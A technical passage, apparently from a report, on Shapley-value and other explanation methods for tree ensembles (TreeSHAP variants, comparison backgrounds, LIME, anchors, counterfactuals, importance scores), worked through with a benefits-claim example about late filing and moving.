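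Lundberg and colleagues also state that only Shapley values have all three properties, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. Revealing the inputs in the same order for everybody also satisfies all three. If a score is the product of three yes/no inputs that are rarely "yes", then for a person with three yeses, the last input revealed gets nearly all the credit. Ruling this out requires a fourth property, symmetry, which gives interchangeable inputs equal values.

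More seriously, the guarantees apply to v rather than to the model itself. An input that the model ignores can still change v and so receive credit without breaking any of the guarantees. Sundararajan and Najmi found several definitions of v in use, each with its own "unique" Shapley values.

Lundberg and colleagues checked the values against human judgement by asking 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache in 12 small scenarios. The consensus matched the Shapley values every time. The comparison assumed that the three symptoms were unrelated, which is the easy case because the main definitions of v then agree.

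### An example with late filing and moving

Suppose a benefits agency has a model trained on 100 past claims, in which people who had recently moved were much more likely to report their income late.

| | Filed late | Filed on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not move | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model gives late filers a score of 0.6 and everyone else 0.2, whether or not they moved. The average score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The tree still tests for moving first and then for late filing on both branches, so it has four leaves. A claimant who moved and filed late scores 0.6, which is 0.20 above the average, and the attribution has to divide that difference between the two inputs.

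The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses the tree's training counts to handle missing inputs. It follows the claimant's branch when a node tests an available input. When a node tests a missing input, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that followed it.

With no information, the average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 on the movers' side and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28 on the other. Half the cases went each way, so v(∅) = 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.40. If only the move is available, the expected score is 0.52. If only the late filing is available, both branches end in a leaf of 0.6, so the expected score is 0.60. It is also 0.60 with both facts. The Shapley values are therefore

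late filing = ½ (0.60 − 0.40) + ½ (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14

moving = ½ (0.52 − 0.40) + ½ (0.60 − 0.60) = 0.06 + 0 = 0.06

A caseworker would see moving listed as a reason for the score, although reversing that entry in the file would not change anybody's score.

The interventional version fills in the missing inputs from background data, the cases with which the claimant is implicitly compared. It copies the claimant's available inputs into every background case, runs the model on these mixed records and averages the results. Here the background is the same 100 claims. If only the move is available, all 100 claims are changed to show a move but keep their own filing dates. Fifty still score 0.6 and fifty still score 0.2, so the average stays at 0.40. If only the late filing is available, all 100 claims are changed to show a late filing and score 0.6.

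| Information available | Path-dependent v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Moved | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Filed late | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The interventional values are

late filing = ½ (0.60 − 0.40) + ½ (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20

moving = ½ (0.40 − 0.40) + ½ (0.60 − 0.60) = 0

A smaller tree that tests only for late filing and has two leaves can give every possible claimant the same score as the original tree. But the smaller tree has no test on moving, so the path-dependent expected score for someone who moved is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The path-dependent values become 0.20 for late filing and 0 for moving. The interventional values don't change, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

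### Why forests contain such trees

Suppose the scores match the shares of past claims that contained an error. The Gini impurity is then 0.48 before any test, 0.45 after a test on moving and 0.40 after a test on late filing. If the algorithm could use either test first, it would therefore choose late filing.

In a random forest, though, late filing will often be unavailable when the computer chooses a split. With 34 inputs, as in Durham's forest, and a random five to choose from at each split, it would be unavailable at the top of about 85 percent of the trees. Moving is a fairly good substitute, so the computer will often use it when late filing is unavailable. It may then use late filing in a lower split, which produces the four-leaf tree.

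Path-dependent values for a forest are the average of the values for its trees. If half the trees had the four-leaf shape and half had two leaves, late filing would get 0.17 and moving 0.03. A real forest would also contain trees that don't test late filing after moving. Those trees do use moving, and the interventional version gives it credit too. An agency can't tell from the path-dependent value alone how much of moving's credit comes from the forest's use of it and how much from the arrangement of the tests.

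The effect can also reverse the order of the reasons. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, built two trees that compute the same function of two inputs but test a different input first. The two first tests are almost equally good by the usual measures, so training could easily have produced either tree. For 27 percent of cases, the path-dependent values for the two inputs are −0.49 and −0.25 in one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. The interventional values are about −0.40 and −0.35 in both trees.

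*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an implicit assumption that the tested input is unrelated to the others. In the four-leaf tree, when the late filing is available and the move is not, the algorithm weights movers and non-movers equally, although 40 of the 50 late filers had moved. This doesn't change the result here because late filers score 0.6 whether or not they moved, but it would matter if moving also affected the score.

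### How TreeSHAP avoids trying every subset

The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, from four with two inputs to more than a billion with 30. Working through all of them takes about T × L × n × 2^n steps, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and n the number of inputs. TreeSHAP takes about T × L × D² steps, where D is the maximum depth. At DWP's settings of 1,500 trees, up to 512 leaves and a depth of nine, TreeSHAP takes at most about 62 million steps per parent, while the direct method would take about 2.5 × 10^16 with 30 inputs.

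This reduction in computation is possible because an ensemble's score is a sum over its trees. Its Shapley values are therefore also sums over the trees, and the algorithm can handle one tree at a time. Whether a case reaches a particular leaf depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it, at most nine in DWP's model, so only those inputs can receive credit from that leaf.

The path-dependent algorithm goes down each tree once, tracking all the sets together. At a test on income, sets that include income follow the person's own branch, while sets that leave it out follow both branches, weighted by the training counts. The algorithm keeps one running total for each set size rather than handling each set separately, because the weight in the Shapley formula depends only on size. At a leaf, it removes one input at a time and compares how much weight arrives with and without that input.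 The difference, multiplied by the leaf's value, is the input's credit from that leaf.

The interventional algorithm compares the person with one background case at a time. Suppose a mixed record reaches a leaf of value w only if it takes a particular a inputs from the person and another b inputs from the background case. Then the leaf adds

w / [ a × C(a + b, a) ]

to each of the a inputs, and subtracts

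w / [ b × C(a + b, b) ]

from each of the b inputs, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, derive the formula in this form. The table below applies it to the four-leaf tree, comparing the late filer who moved with someone who did neither.

| Leaf | From the claimant | From the background case | Late filing | Moving |
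|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, late: 0.6 | Both inputs | None | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Moved, on time: 0.2 | Moving | Filing | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Did not move, late: 0.6 | Filing | Moving | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Did not move, on time: 0.2 | None | Both inputs | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | +0.4 | 0 |

The credits for moving cancel out. Late filing gets a value of 0.4 when compared with each of the 50 on-time filers in the background and zero when compared with each of the 50 late filers, so its average is 0.20, as before.

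This takes about T × L × R steps for R background cases, so analysts have tended to use small backgrounds. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 cases, and Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. A small sample adds random error to the reasons. In the example, late filing's value is 0.4 times the share of on-time filers in the background. With 100 random cases, that share would typically be off by 5 percentage points and the value by 0.02. That error could reverse the order of two nearly tied reasons.

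Newer algorithms have largely removed the need for small backgrounds. With PLTreeShap, published in 2023, the amount of computation grows with the sum of the number of people and the number of background cases, rather than their product. Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF records which tests on the path to a leaf each case would pass. A path with nine tests allows at most 512 patterns of passes and failures, so millions of background cases fall into a few hundred groups. WOODELF explained 3 million cases with 127 inputs against a background of 5 million in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

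WOODELF computes both versions of the values, so speed is no longer a good reason to prefer the path-dependent one. Analysts may still use it out of habit. In the tutorial *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*, the two lines of code for an XGBoost model give the explainer the model but no background data, so the software has nothing to substitute and has to rely on the training counts. An analyst who copies those lines gets path-dependent values, perhaps without realizing there was a choice.

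An additive model, such as an explainable boosting machine, does not need these algorithms. Filom and colleagues show that an input's interventional Shapley value in such a model is the height of its curve for this person minus the curve's average height, plus half the contribution of any pairwise term that includes the input, calculated in a similar way.

### The model's use of an input, or the information it carries

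Whether moving should get 0.06 or zero in the four-leaf tree depends on whether an attribution should describe how the model uses an input or how much information the input carries. Researchers call the first kind "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The interventional version is the first kind. The second kind requires v(S) to be the average score of real people who share the person's values for the inputs in S. Movers in the example average 0.52, so on this view moving does carry some information.

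The best argument for attributions that describe what the model uses is that people can check them. Suppose a claimant is told that moving raised the score, but the model doesn't use that input. If the agency runs the file again without the move, the score will be the same, which shows that the reason was false as an account of how the agency reached its decision. Sundararajan and Najmi point to a similar danger in fairness checks, where an attribution based on information may give a large value to an input that the model is not allowed to use and does not use, leading an inspector to the wrong conclusion. Rudin thinks ProPublica made a similar mistake about race in COMPAS.

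American credit law also supports explaining a decision by the features the model used. Lenders who refuse an application must state their main reasons. If they used a scoring system, the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, limits those reasons to factors "actually scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that one purpose of notices of refusal is to discourage discrimination. The notices fail to serve that purpose if a lender can give an innocent reason in place of the real one.

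Information is also hard to measure. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten inputs. Attributions based on the model's average score for patients with matching values also credited the other seven. When they added tiny random noise to the measurements, all ten inputs got the same attribution. Every measurement was now unique, so any one of them identified the patient and accounted for the whole score. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

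The best argument for basing attributions on information is that a model can use one of several overlapping inputs rather than another by accident. Suppose an agency records house moves in two fields that nearly always agree. This month's model might use only the first field and next month's only the second. Interventional values would then shift from the first field to the second, even though claimants and their risks had not changed. Attributions based on information would stay about the same.

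The interventional version can also run the model on records that no real person could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a credit card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use. Replacing only one of the three produces a contradictory record, and no training case shows how the model should score it. Replacing all three together avoids this, but other odd combinations may remain.

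Some users also care more about the world than about the model. Movers in the example file are late filing four times as often as other claimants. A benefits office that knew this might send movers a reminder, but a Shapley value of zero for moving would not reveal the pattern.

Sudjianto and Burakov measure the information in a fact by how much it changes the estimated risk once the rest of the record is known. Suppose 10 percent of applicants with otherwise identical records default, and an applicant's card use raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the card use supplies log(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence. By this measure, moving carries no information about our late filer, because the filing date already determines the score. The path-dependent value of 0.06 is the average of 0.12, when the filing date is missing, and zero, when it is known,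 and it is not obvious that anyone needs that average. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit data, the evidence from card use among declined applicants averaged 0.43 over all orders of adding the facts, but only 0.19 when card use was added last.

The case for describing how the model uses its inputs is stronger when the aim is to give reasons for a decision. The model's output contributed to the decision, so the person affected should get reasons that someone can test by running the model. Sudjianto and Burakov agree that their measure does not supply reasons for refusing credit. An agency that wants to study risk among its claimants has a legitimate use for the information an input carries, but it should estimate that information directly. One way is to train a second model to predict the first model's probabilities without that input, and then compare the two. In the simulation,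 this method's typical errors were between 0.09 and 0.18 log-odds units, which was accurate enough for card use and late payments. For instalment debt, the error was nearly as large as the real differences between applicants.

Path-dependent values don't suit either purpose well. In the example, they describe the information a feature carries if the tree first tests for moving, but the model's use of the feature if the tree tests only for late filing.

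### Comparing the person with whom?

An analyst who chooses the interventional version still has to choose the background. Late filing gets 0.20 when the background is all 100 claims, 0.40 when it is only the on-time filers, and zero when it is only the late filers. Each value is correct for a comparison between the claimant's score and that group's average, and Shapley's formula does not determine which group to use.

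Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in this freedom. If a lender compares an applicant with someone of the same age, age receives an attribution of zero, and the explanation is limited to things the applicant might be able to change. But an agency could also hide an awkward reason for a decision by choosing a background of people who match the applicant on that feature.

Credit refusals are the best-studied case. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo, 2022) proposes comparing each refused applicant with a reference profile. Related inputs are grouped into a single factor, such as credit history, and the refusal notice names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Six factors give only 64 possible sets of factors for each reference profile, so a lender can run the model on all of them.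 Adding up TreeSHAP's values for the separate inputs is not a reliable substitute, because the total generally differs from the Shapley value of the factor as a whole.

The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two examples of acceptable comparison groups: applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the passing score, because the notice must explain the refusal and should show where the applicant fell short. Nair and colleagues allow this but illustrate their method with a profile at the 75th percentile, counted in the favourable direction, on every input. Comparing an applicant with such a strong borrower could produce reasons that also apply to many approved applicants.

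A rule to use applicants who only just passed still allows many different comparison groups. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and examined 400 declined applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group was chosen at random, and the other contained the people most similar to the applicant, measured by how many of the model's trees put both records in the same leaf.

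Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the declined applicants. The model's errors had a much smaller effect. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written, changed the leading reason for about 7 percent.

The next table describes one declined applicant. The contributions are in log-odds, and a positive number counts against the applicant.

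| | Applicant | Random passing group | Similar passing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Any account 30 or more days overdue | Yes | 54% of group | 100% of group |
| Contribution of late payments | – | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | – | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of age of credit file | – | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, all six factors | – | 1.76 | 1.75 |

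Compared with the random group, the applicant has ordinary card use but stands out for late payments. Everyone in the similar group also has late payments, so card use becomes the main difference. The researchers picked this applicant because the switch was unusually large. The data are also simulated, so the 32 percent may not apply to a real lender.

The age of the credit file counts against the applicant in the first comparison, even though the oldest account is more than 24 years old. The researchers deliberately included an interaction that makes a young file less risky when card use is high. The attribution is correct for this model, but a notice that listed "long credit history" as a reason for refusal would confuse the recipient.

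Credit rules don't bind a benefits or child maintenance agency, but its choice of comparison group matters just as much. If the agency acts on the k highest scores, the natural comparison group is people just below the cutoff. The agency should fix the group before anyone looks at individual cases, then check how often another reasonable group would change the main reason. If it would change in around one case in three, the agency should not call a single input "the main reason" without naming the comparison group.

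Splitting joint effects between features can also lower the rank of an important reason. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that entry was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

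Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing. This method would therefore attribute none of the penalty to either factor, while Shapley values would divide it between them. An agency that wants people to find errors in their files may need to report the effects of single changes alongside the Shapley values.

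### Log-odds or probability

A random forest that averages probabilities gives Shapley values in units of probability. A boosted model for a yes/no outcome adds up its trees in log-odds, so TreeSHAP's exact values are in log-odds too. A log-odds value has no fixed equivalent in probability. An input that adds 1.2 to the log-odds moves one person from 50 to 77 percent but another only from 2 to 6 percent. Lundberg and colleagues found no simple, exact way to adjust the values for a change of scale, so they offered an approximation.

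The scales differ because the average of log-odds is not the log-odds of the average probability. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, half of a group has log-odds of 0 and the other half has log-odds of 4. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent. But the two halves have probabilities of 50 and 98 percent, which average 74 percent.

This can change the leading reason. For example, an invented maintenance model adds a payment term and a job term. The parent whose score is being explained has log-odds of 0, or a probability of 50 percent, and the background consists of two other parents. The first has a payment term 5 units lower than the explained parent's and a job term 1 unit lower. The second has the same payment term as the explained parent and a job term 3 units lower.

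In log-odds, payments get (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and the job gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so payments come first.

Measured in probability, the first background parent starts at 0.2 percent (log-odds of −6). Substituting our parent's payment record raises this to 26.9 percent (−1), while substituting only the job record raises it to 0.7 percent (−5). Averaged over the two orders, payments account for 38.0 percentage points and the job for 11.8. The second background parent starts at 4.7 percent (−3) and differs from our parent only in the job, which accounts for the whole 45.3-point difference.

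| | Payments | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, first background parent | 5 | 1 |
| Log-odds, second background parent | 0 | 3 |
| Log-odds, average | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Probability, first background parent | 38.0 points | 11.8 points |
| Probability, second background parent | 0 points | 45.3 points |
| Probability, average | 19.0 points | 28.5 points |

The job now ranks first. Both scales give the same order for each background parent separately, but the order changes when the analyst averages over the parents. Background parents with very low risk have a large effect on the log-odds average, because the difference between a risk of 0.7 percent and 0.2 percent is a whole unit on that scale and half a percentage point on the probability scale.

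A threshold picks out the same people on either scale, so the decision gives no reason to prefer one. Log-odds values are exact and match how a boosted model adds up its trees. Probability values are easier to relate to the figures caseworkers see, but they require more computation or an approximation. Using a background of people close to the threshold reduces the conflict between the scales, because it leaves out the very low-risk cases that strongly affect the log-odds average.

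## Other explanation methods for tree ensembles

Shapley values average each fact's effect on a person's score over every order in which the facts could be revealed. Other methods follow a single order, fit a linear model to the scores of similar cases, find a rule that guarantees the decision, or search for a change that would reverse it. Each method explains something different, so it helps to apply them all to the same claimant, who moved, filed late and scored 0.6 when the average was 0.4.

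### Split-path contributions

Every point in a tree has an average score, which is the average over the training cases that reached it. The program TreeInterpreter credits each test with the change in that average along the person's path. In the four-leaf tree, the average is 0.40 at the top, 0.52 after the test on moving and 0.60 after the test on late filing, so

moving = 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12

late filing = 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08

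Moving now ranks first, although the model gives movers and non-movers the same scores. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the same averages but also includes the order in which late filing comes first, so it gave moving only 0.06. In the two-leaf tree, which has no test on moving, late filing gets the whole 0.20.

Ando Saabas, who wrote TreeInterpreter, explains its method in *Why model interpretation?*. The program averages each input's contributions over the trees in a random forest, but would have to add them for a boosted model. In both cases, the contributions sum to the person's score minus the average score.

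A reader of Saabas's post compared two houses whose records differed only in living area. Both had the same number of rooms, but that number contributed −96 to one price and −44 to the other. Saabas replied that a different result at one test near the top of a tree can send a house down a branch with quite different tests. The same input value can therefore contribute different amounts, depending on the path the house takes through the tree.

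Inputs that matter only in combination cause a further problem. *Random forest interpretation* (2016) gives an example in which the average stays at 0.5 after the first test and the second test settles the prediction. The first input gets no credit and the second gets all of it, though neither is useful without the other. Later versions of TreeInterpreter can instead credit each change in the average jointly to all the inputs tested up to that point. The late filer's explanation would then show 0.12 for moving alone and 0.08 for moving and late filing together, so a caseworker would still not learn that moving is irrelevant.

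The method is fast and uses no random sampling. But TreeSHAP is now fast too, so there is little reason to give a claimant an explanation that depends on which test happened to come first in a tree.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the ensemble's outputs on artificial cases near the person. It answers the question of which facts go with higher or lower scores in that neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard program, which handles numerical inputs as follows:

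1. It divides each input's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training cases.
2. It creates 5,000 artificial cases. For each input, it picks a bin at random and then a value within that bin.
3. It runs the ensemble on every artificial case.
4. It gives each case a weight of exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of inputs that fall outside the person's bins and ν is the kernel width.
5. It fits a weighted linear model that records only whether each input is in the person's bin. The coefficients are the explanation.

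The late-filing example has only yes/no inputs, so it needs no bins. One line fits the model exactly:

score = 0.2 + 0.4 × filed late + 0 × moved

Late filing gets 0.4 and moving gets 0 for any kernel width. The 0.4 is the full difference between filing late and filing on time, while the interventional Shapley value of 0.20 is the difference from the average claimant.

No linear model fits a real ensemble exactly, so the explanation depends on the analyst's choices. The standard program samples each input separately, ignoring correlations between inputs, so some of the records it generates could not belong to a real person. Interventional Shapley values have the same problem.

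The kernel width determines how quickly distant cases lose weight. With d inputs, the default is ν = √(0.75d), so an artificial case outside all of the claimant's bins has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, about half that of a case that matches on every input. This is a loose definition of "near". However, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, and that a coefficient can change sign as the kernel narrows. They consider the default width satisfactory for this reason.

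Binning can distort LIME's coefficients more seriously. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for each day a report is late, and lateness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 days. With four equal bins, a claimant who is 51 days late falls in the third, where the average is 62.5 days. The other three bins average 45.8 days, so LIME's coefficient is 0.01 × (62.5 − 45.8) = 0.17. A claimant who is 49 days late falls in the second bin and gets −0.17. With five bins, both claimants fall in the middle one, whose average of 50 days equals the average of the others, so the coefficient is zero. The coefficient changes even though the model treats each day of lateness the same way. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, changing from four bins to five removed nearly all of LIME's coefficients for a linear model.

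If a tree model gives high scores only in one small region, LIME can give a person far from that region a large coefficient for an input whose bin overlaps with it, even though the score may not change at all near that person. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this to be less visible with many inputs, because such overlaps are rarer. They also prove that LIME gives no credit to inputs the model ignores, apart from sampling noise.

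An analyst can at least check how well the line fits. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) applied LIME to a boosted model trained on simulated data in which only four of the twelve inputs affected the outcome. For three cases with low, medium and high scores, the line explained 72, 57 and 40 percent of the variation in the model's nearby outputs, respectively. In the high-scoring case, the largest contribution came from an input that was noise. Hall notes that the boosted model itself may have been partly at fault, but a line with a fit of 40 percent is too inaccurate to show whether it was.

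Repeating the run does not replace this check. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran the linear version repeatedly on eight datasets. The coefficients were almost the same each time, with an average similarity of at least 0.98 out of 1, yet the share of variation explained ranged from 24 to 89 percent. Their model was a neural network, but a linear explanation of a forest can also be repeatable and still wrong.

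### Anchors

Suppose the agency flags every claimant with a score of 0.5 or more. An anchor is a short rule that is enough to keep the decision the same, almost regardless of the person's other facts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, who had earlier developed LIME, require that

P(same decision, given that the rule holds) ≥ τ

where τ is usually 0.95. They call this probability the rule's precision, which is different from precision at capacity because it compares the model only with itself. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the widest coverage, meaning the share of cases to which it applies.

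For the late filer, the rule "filed late" has a precision of 100 percent and covers half of all claims. The precision of "moved" depends on how the analyst samples. It is 50 percent if the program sets each sampled claim to "moved" and leaves the filing date unchanged, and 80 percent if the program samples only claims from people who really moved. Neither figure reaches 0.95, but an analyst who used the second method and set τ to 0.75 would get "moved" as a sufficient reason for the flag.

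The program starts with an empty rule. It tries adding each fact about the person, estimates the precision of each resulting rule by running the model on sampled cases, and keeps the best. It uses most of its samples on the most promising rules, and stops when the samples give enough confidence that a rule's precision has reached τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried anchors on a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted re-arrest after prison. One anchor for a "re-arrested" prediction was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime that was not against property. Race and gender appeared in the anchors often enough for the researchers to call the model unfair for bail decisions. This is a good use of anchors because a developer can see the problem without any arithmetic.

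Borderline cases tend to need longer rules. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), some anchors for tree ensembles on the same re-arrest data had 17 conditions, too many for most people to use. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the program may find no rule if τ is too strict.

Two anchors that are each right 95 percent of the time can also apply to the same person and point to opposite decisions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* counted the pairs of anchors with opposite predictions that could overlap in this way. For boosted trees, the share was 0.3 percent on the re-arrest data, 2.5 percent on loans and 4.0 percent on incomes. Random forests had slightly lower shares.

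Random sampling can produce different rules even for the same person. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports that repeated runs of the program on unchanged COMPAS records gave an average of seven different rules per person. All of them may be valid, since a decision can have several sufficient reasons, but an agency that prints one in a letter has picked it more or less by chance.

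### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For the late filer it is simple: with timely filing, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the flag disappears. Not moving leaves the score at 0.6, so it changes nothing. In general, the task is to find a record x that

minimizes cost(x, x₀), subject to decision(x) = the desired decision

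where x₀ is the person's actual record. The analyst has to define the cost. One option is to count the inputs that change, and another is to add up the sizes of the changes. The second requires a judgement about, say, how many days of lateness equal one change of address.

For many other models, a computer can find a counterfactual by following the slope of the score. This does not work for a tree ensemble because its score changes in steps. Moving a filing date by one day usually has no effect unless the date crosses a cut-off in some tree, which makes the score jump.

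With a single tree, it is easy to find the smallest change that would give a person the desired decision. The computer finds the smallest change that would move the person into each leaf with that decision, then picks the smallest of these. A forest is harder because each region where its prediction is constant is an overlap of one leaf from every tree, and there can be many such regions. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted them for several small datasets and passed a million after only a handful of trees.

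They solve this by searching only the regions that contain at least one real case. These regions can't outnumber the cases, so the search takes less than a second even for large forests. The search usually doesn't find the smallest possible change, but its result is more likely to describe somebody who could exist.

Other programs find the smallest change and prove that it is the smallest. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) turns the search into a set of equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses a more compact version, which first lists every cut-off for each input across all the trees. Moving an input's value between two neighbouring cut-offs doesn't change the model's output, so the solver only has to choose one interval per input.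 It must also choose exactly one leaf in each tree, so that the leaves match the intervals and the sum of their values gives the desired decision.

With 100 trees, each up to five tests deep, this version proved that the change it found was the smallest possible in nearly every case. The median time for random forests that average probabilities was between 1 and 12 seconds, depending on the dataset. The largest ensembles in the study had 500 trees of that depth, or 100 trees eight tests deep. DWP's maintenance model has 1,500 trees, three times the most in the study.

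Approximate searches are quicker to build but can mislead people. Khouna and colleagues note that some have recommended changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and that the excess can vary from person to person. Parmentier and Vidal note that the result may depend on where the search starts, so the same person could get different advice on different days.

The smallest change that alters a prediction may still be useless if the resulting record is unrealistic. Khouna and colleagues checked whether the nearest counterfactuals resembled real records, using a program that flags a record as an outlier if a few random tests are enough to separate it from the others. The share that passed ranged from 18 to 96 percent across datasets. When the researchers made plausibility a requirement of the search, every counterfactual passed, and the median search took 9 to 43 seconds.

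A claimant may be unable to reach a plausible record if it differs from their own in something they cannot change, such as age. The analyst can set the solver to hold such inputs fixed, or to let age only increase. Someone who knows the benefit has to supply these restrictions, because the model's data do not show which facts a claimant controls. Changing one input can also change another. For example, a claimant who works more hours to raise their recorded income may lose a childcare entitlement that is also an input.

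The late filer's counterfactual is short and plausible, since 10 of the 50 movers filed on time, but the deadline has passed. The claimant can act on it only by filing the next report on time or by showing that the agency recorded the wrong date.

### Importance scores for the whole model

Developers often want to know which inputs matter across all cases. One measure, impurity importance, takes almost no computation beyond training. The computer takes the drop in impurity at each test, weights it by the share of cases that reached the test, and adds up the weighted drops for each input. In the four-leaf tree, impurity falls from 0.480 to 0.451 at the test on moving, then to 0.400 at the tests on late filing. Moving therefore gets 36 percent of the total drop and late filing gets 64 percent. In the two-leaf tree, late filing gets 100 percent.

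This score is biased towards inputs with many different values, because they give the computer more chances to find a cut-off that works by luck. Suppose four claims reach a branching point, and two of them contain errors. If a useless yes/no input splits the claims into two pairs, it separates the errors perfectly in a third of all arrangements and leaves impurity unchanged in the rest, so the average drop in impurity is 0.17. A useless input with four different values, such as a claim number, offers three cut-offs. At least one of them always reduces impurity, and the average drop from the best one is 0.28. Deep trees have many branching points with only a few cases, so a claim number can rank high on the list.

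A sensible remedy is to measure the drops on cases not used to grow the tree, where cut-offs that worked only by chance stop working. The *tree.interpreter* package on R-universe does this for random forests, using the cases left out of each tree's random sample.

Permutation importance measures how much a finished model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one column, so that each person gets somebody else's value. If the scores in the example match the true shares of claims with errors, the average squared error is 0.20. Shuffling the filing column gives half the claimants a score that is wrong by 0.4, which raises the error by 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. Shuffling the moving column has no effect. The result is the same for both trees because the method uses only the model's outputs.

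When inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them creates unusual records, such as a full-time worker with no earnings, and the error then partly reflects how the model handles cases absent from its training data. Shuffling can also understate the importance of related inputs. If the agency stores late filing in two identical columns and the forest relies equally on both, shuffling one column moves the affected scores by only 0.2. The error rises by 0.02, so each column looks a quarter as important as the single column did. Shuffling both together raises the error by 0.08, as before. An analyst who drops inputs of low importance one at a time should therefore retest after each removal.

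Neither score shows whether an input raises or lowers the risk, but a partial dependence plot does. It sets one input to the same value for everybody and plots the model's average score for each value. If all 100 claimants filed late, the average would be 0.6, and if all filed on time, it would be 0.2. The average stays at 0.4 whether or not they moved. As Hall points out, these averages can hide opposite effects in different groups, so plotting some individual cases as well is useful.

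A surrogate tree is a small tree trained to predict the ensemble's scores instead of the real outcomes. It gives a rough flow chart of the whole model. In the example, the surrogate would test late filing once and match every score. Surrogates of real ensembles are imperfect, so Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations applies to them in full. Hall advises analysts always to report the surrogate's error, because little theory guarantees that a surrogate resembles the original model.

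Analysts tend to read too much into the diagram, treating inputs near the top as important and inputs directly above and below each other as possibly interacting. In the four-leaf tree, late filing sits directly below moving, but the two do not interact. Such patterns are worth testing on the ensemble itself.

The table assumes that the analyst explains the same trained model with the same data and settings each time. Fixing the random seed would make every method repeatable, but it would only hide the variation between seeds.

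| Method | Question it answers | Settings to choose | Same result on repeated runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-path contributions | How did the average score change along this person's path? | Separate or joint contributions | Yes |
| LIME | Which facts go with higher or lower scores near this person? | Sampling, number of cases, kernel width, bins | Not exactly; more artificial cases help |
| Anchors | Which facts are enough to keep the decision the same? | Precision threshold, sampling, bins | Often not |
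| Counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | Cost of each change, fixed inputs, plausibility | Exact search: yes, except for ties. Approximate search: not always |
| Impurity importance | Which inputs did most to separate outcomes in the trees? | Training cases or left-out cases | Yes |
| Permutation importance | How much worse does the model do without the information in a column? | Error measure, number of shuffles, grouping of inputs | Not exactly; averaging over shuffles helps |
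| Partial dependence | How does the average score change with one input? | Cases to average over, values to plot | Yes |
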